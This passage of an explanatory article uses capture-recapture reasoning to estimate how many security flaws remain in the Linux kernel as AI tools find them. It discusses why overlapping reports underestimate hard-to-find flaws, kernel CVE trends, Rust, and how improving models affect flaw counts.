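Independent reports of the same flaw waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that an attacker with similar tools could find it. How often reports overlap also depends on how many flaws there are. If two people each find ten flaws out of 50 equally easy ones, they will have two in common on average. If there are 50,000, they will almost never find the same one.

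Ecologists use this principle to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many in a second catch have marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and an estimate from the overlap between OpenAI's two runs would work the same way. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a file system. A second team, working independently, finds 50, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. If two searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

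*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150.

The teams have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

The estimate becomes much too low when some flaws are far easier to find than others. Suppose the file system really has 550 flaws. Fifty are easy, and each team finds any one of them with a probability of 80%. The other 500 are hard, and each team finds any one of them with a probability of 2%. On average, each team then finds 40 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. The two lists share about 32 easy flaws (80% × 80% × 50) and almost no hard ones, so the formula gives

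50 × 50 / 32 ≈ 78.

Together the teams have found 68 flaws, so it looks as if only ten are left. The real number is 482.

Two teams that use the same model will make this error worse, because they tend to find and miss the same flaws. The error goes the other way if one team searches drivers and the other searches networking code, because they will have hardly any flaws in common however few there are. The method also assumes that nobody fixes flaws or adds new ones between the two searches. A small overlap makes the result unstable. If the first two teams had only two flaws in common, the estimate would be 1,500, but one more shared flaw would reduce it to 1,000.

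A rough calculation for the kernel illustrates the first problem. The security team was getting about 50 reports a week in early 2026 and saw duplicates every day, so at least seven a week. Suppose each new report could match any of the 200 reports from the previous four weeks. If all flaws were equally easy to find, there would be about 50 × 200 / 7 ≈ 1,400 of them. But versions 7.0 to 7.2 alone contained fixes for more than 3,000 flaws with CVEs, and OpenAI's October run then exploited 948. People were evidently reporting the same easy flaws repeatedly, so the number of duplicates is little help in estimating how many harder ones remain.

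### Old flaws, new code and stronger models

Kroah-Hartman regards the rise in CVEs as a sign that developers are fixing old problems, not writing worse code. "The bill is coming due for decades of uninvestment", one of the slides reads. Version 5.15, released in 2021, introduced more of the flaws with CVEs than any other version. It added ksmbd, where Heelan and o3 found their flaws, and a large new driver for Windows disks. Old code that nobody changes contains a limited number of flaws, and each correct fix removes one.

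Records of which version introduced each flaw are weaker evidence about new code, however. People have had about five years to find the flaws in 5.15 but only months to find those in 7.1. Kernel bugs often go unfixed for years, so the newest versions would look cleaner for now even if developers were adding flaws as fast as ever.

The nine flaws that Alsawaf's report singles out are a small sample, but they include new ones, even though the report left out flaws that affected only a few recent versions. The oldest entered the kernel in version 3.1, released in 2011. Four entered in version 6.10 or later, so they were at most about two years old.

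Every release also brings in well over ten thousand commits, and any of them can add a flaw, including the fixes and clean-ups that AI tools now produce in large numbers. Automatic review may catch some of these flaws before they enter the kernel. Writing new drivers in Rust should prevent others, because Rust's compiler rejects many common C mistakes with memory and locks, but most of the existing C code will stay. Kroah-Hartman expects new parts of the kernel to use Rust more and more, but called it "not a silver bullet", according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*.

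Whether the stock of flaws is shrinking also depends on which flaws one counts. Suppose that current models could find 3,000 flaws in the kernel, that they find 30% of those remaining in each release, and that developers add 300 new ones per release. The models would then find 900 flaws in the first release, 720 in the second, 594 in the third and 506 in the fourth. The count would keep falling towards 300, the number developers add per release. If a stronger model could then find another 3,000 old flaws, the next release's count would be 900 higher than it would otherwise have been.

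A falling CVE count would thus show that people were using up the flaws current models can find, but not that the kernel was running out of flaws. The count had not fallen by August 2026, since it was higher for Linux 7.2 than for 7.0. OpenAI's October run also exploited far more flaws than its July run. But spending and the number of people searching were also growing, which could hide a decline in the number of flaws left.

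Following a fixed set of old code would be more informative. If people kept searching the parts of the kernel unchanged since 2020 just as hard, and each new model found fewer flaws there than the last, the number of old flaws remaining would be falling. Kernel CVE records usually list the version in which a flaw entered, so anyone could count the old flaws that developers fix in each release. But the records do not include how hard people searched, so a low count could mean that they had started looking elsewhere.
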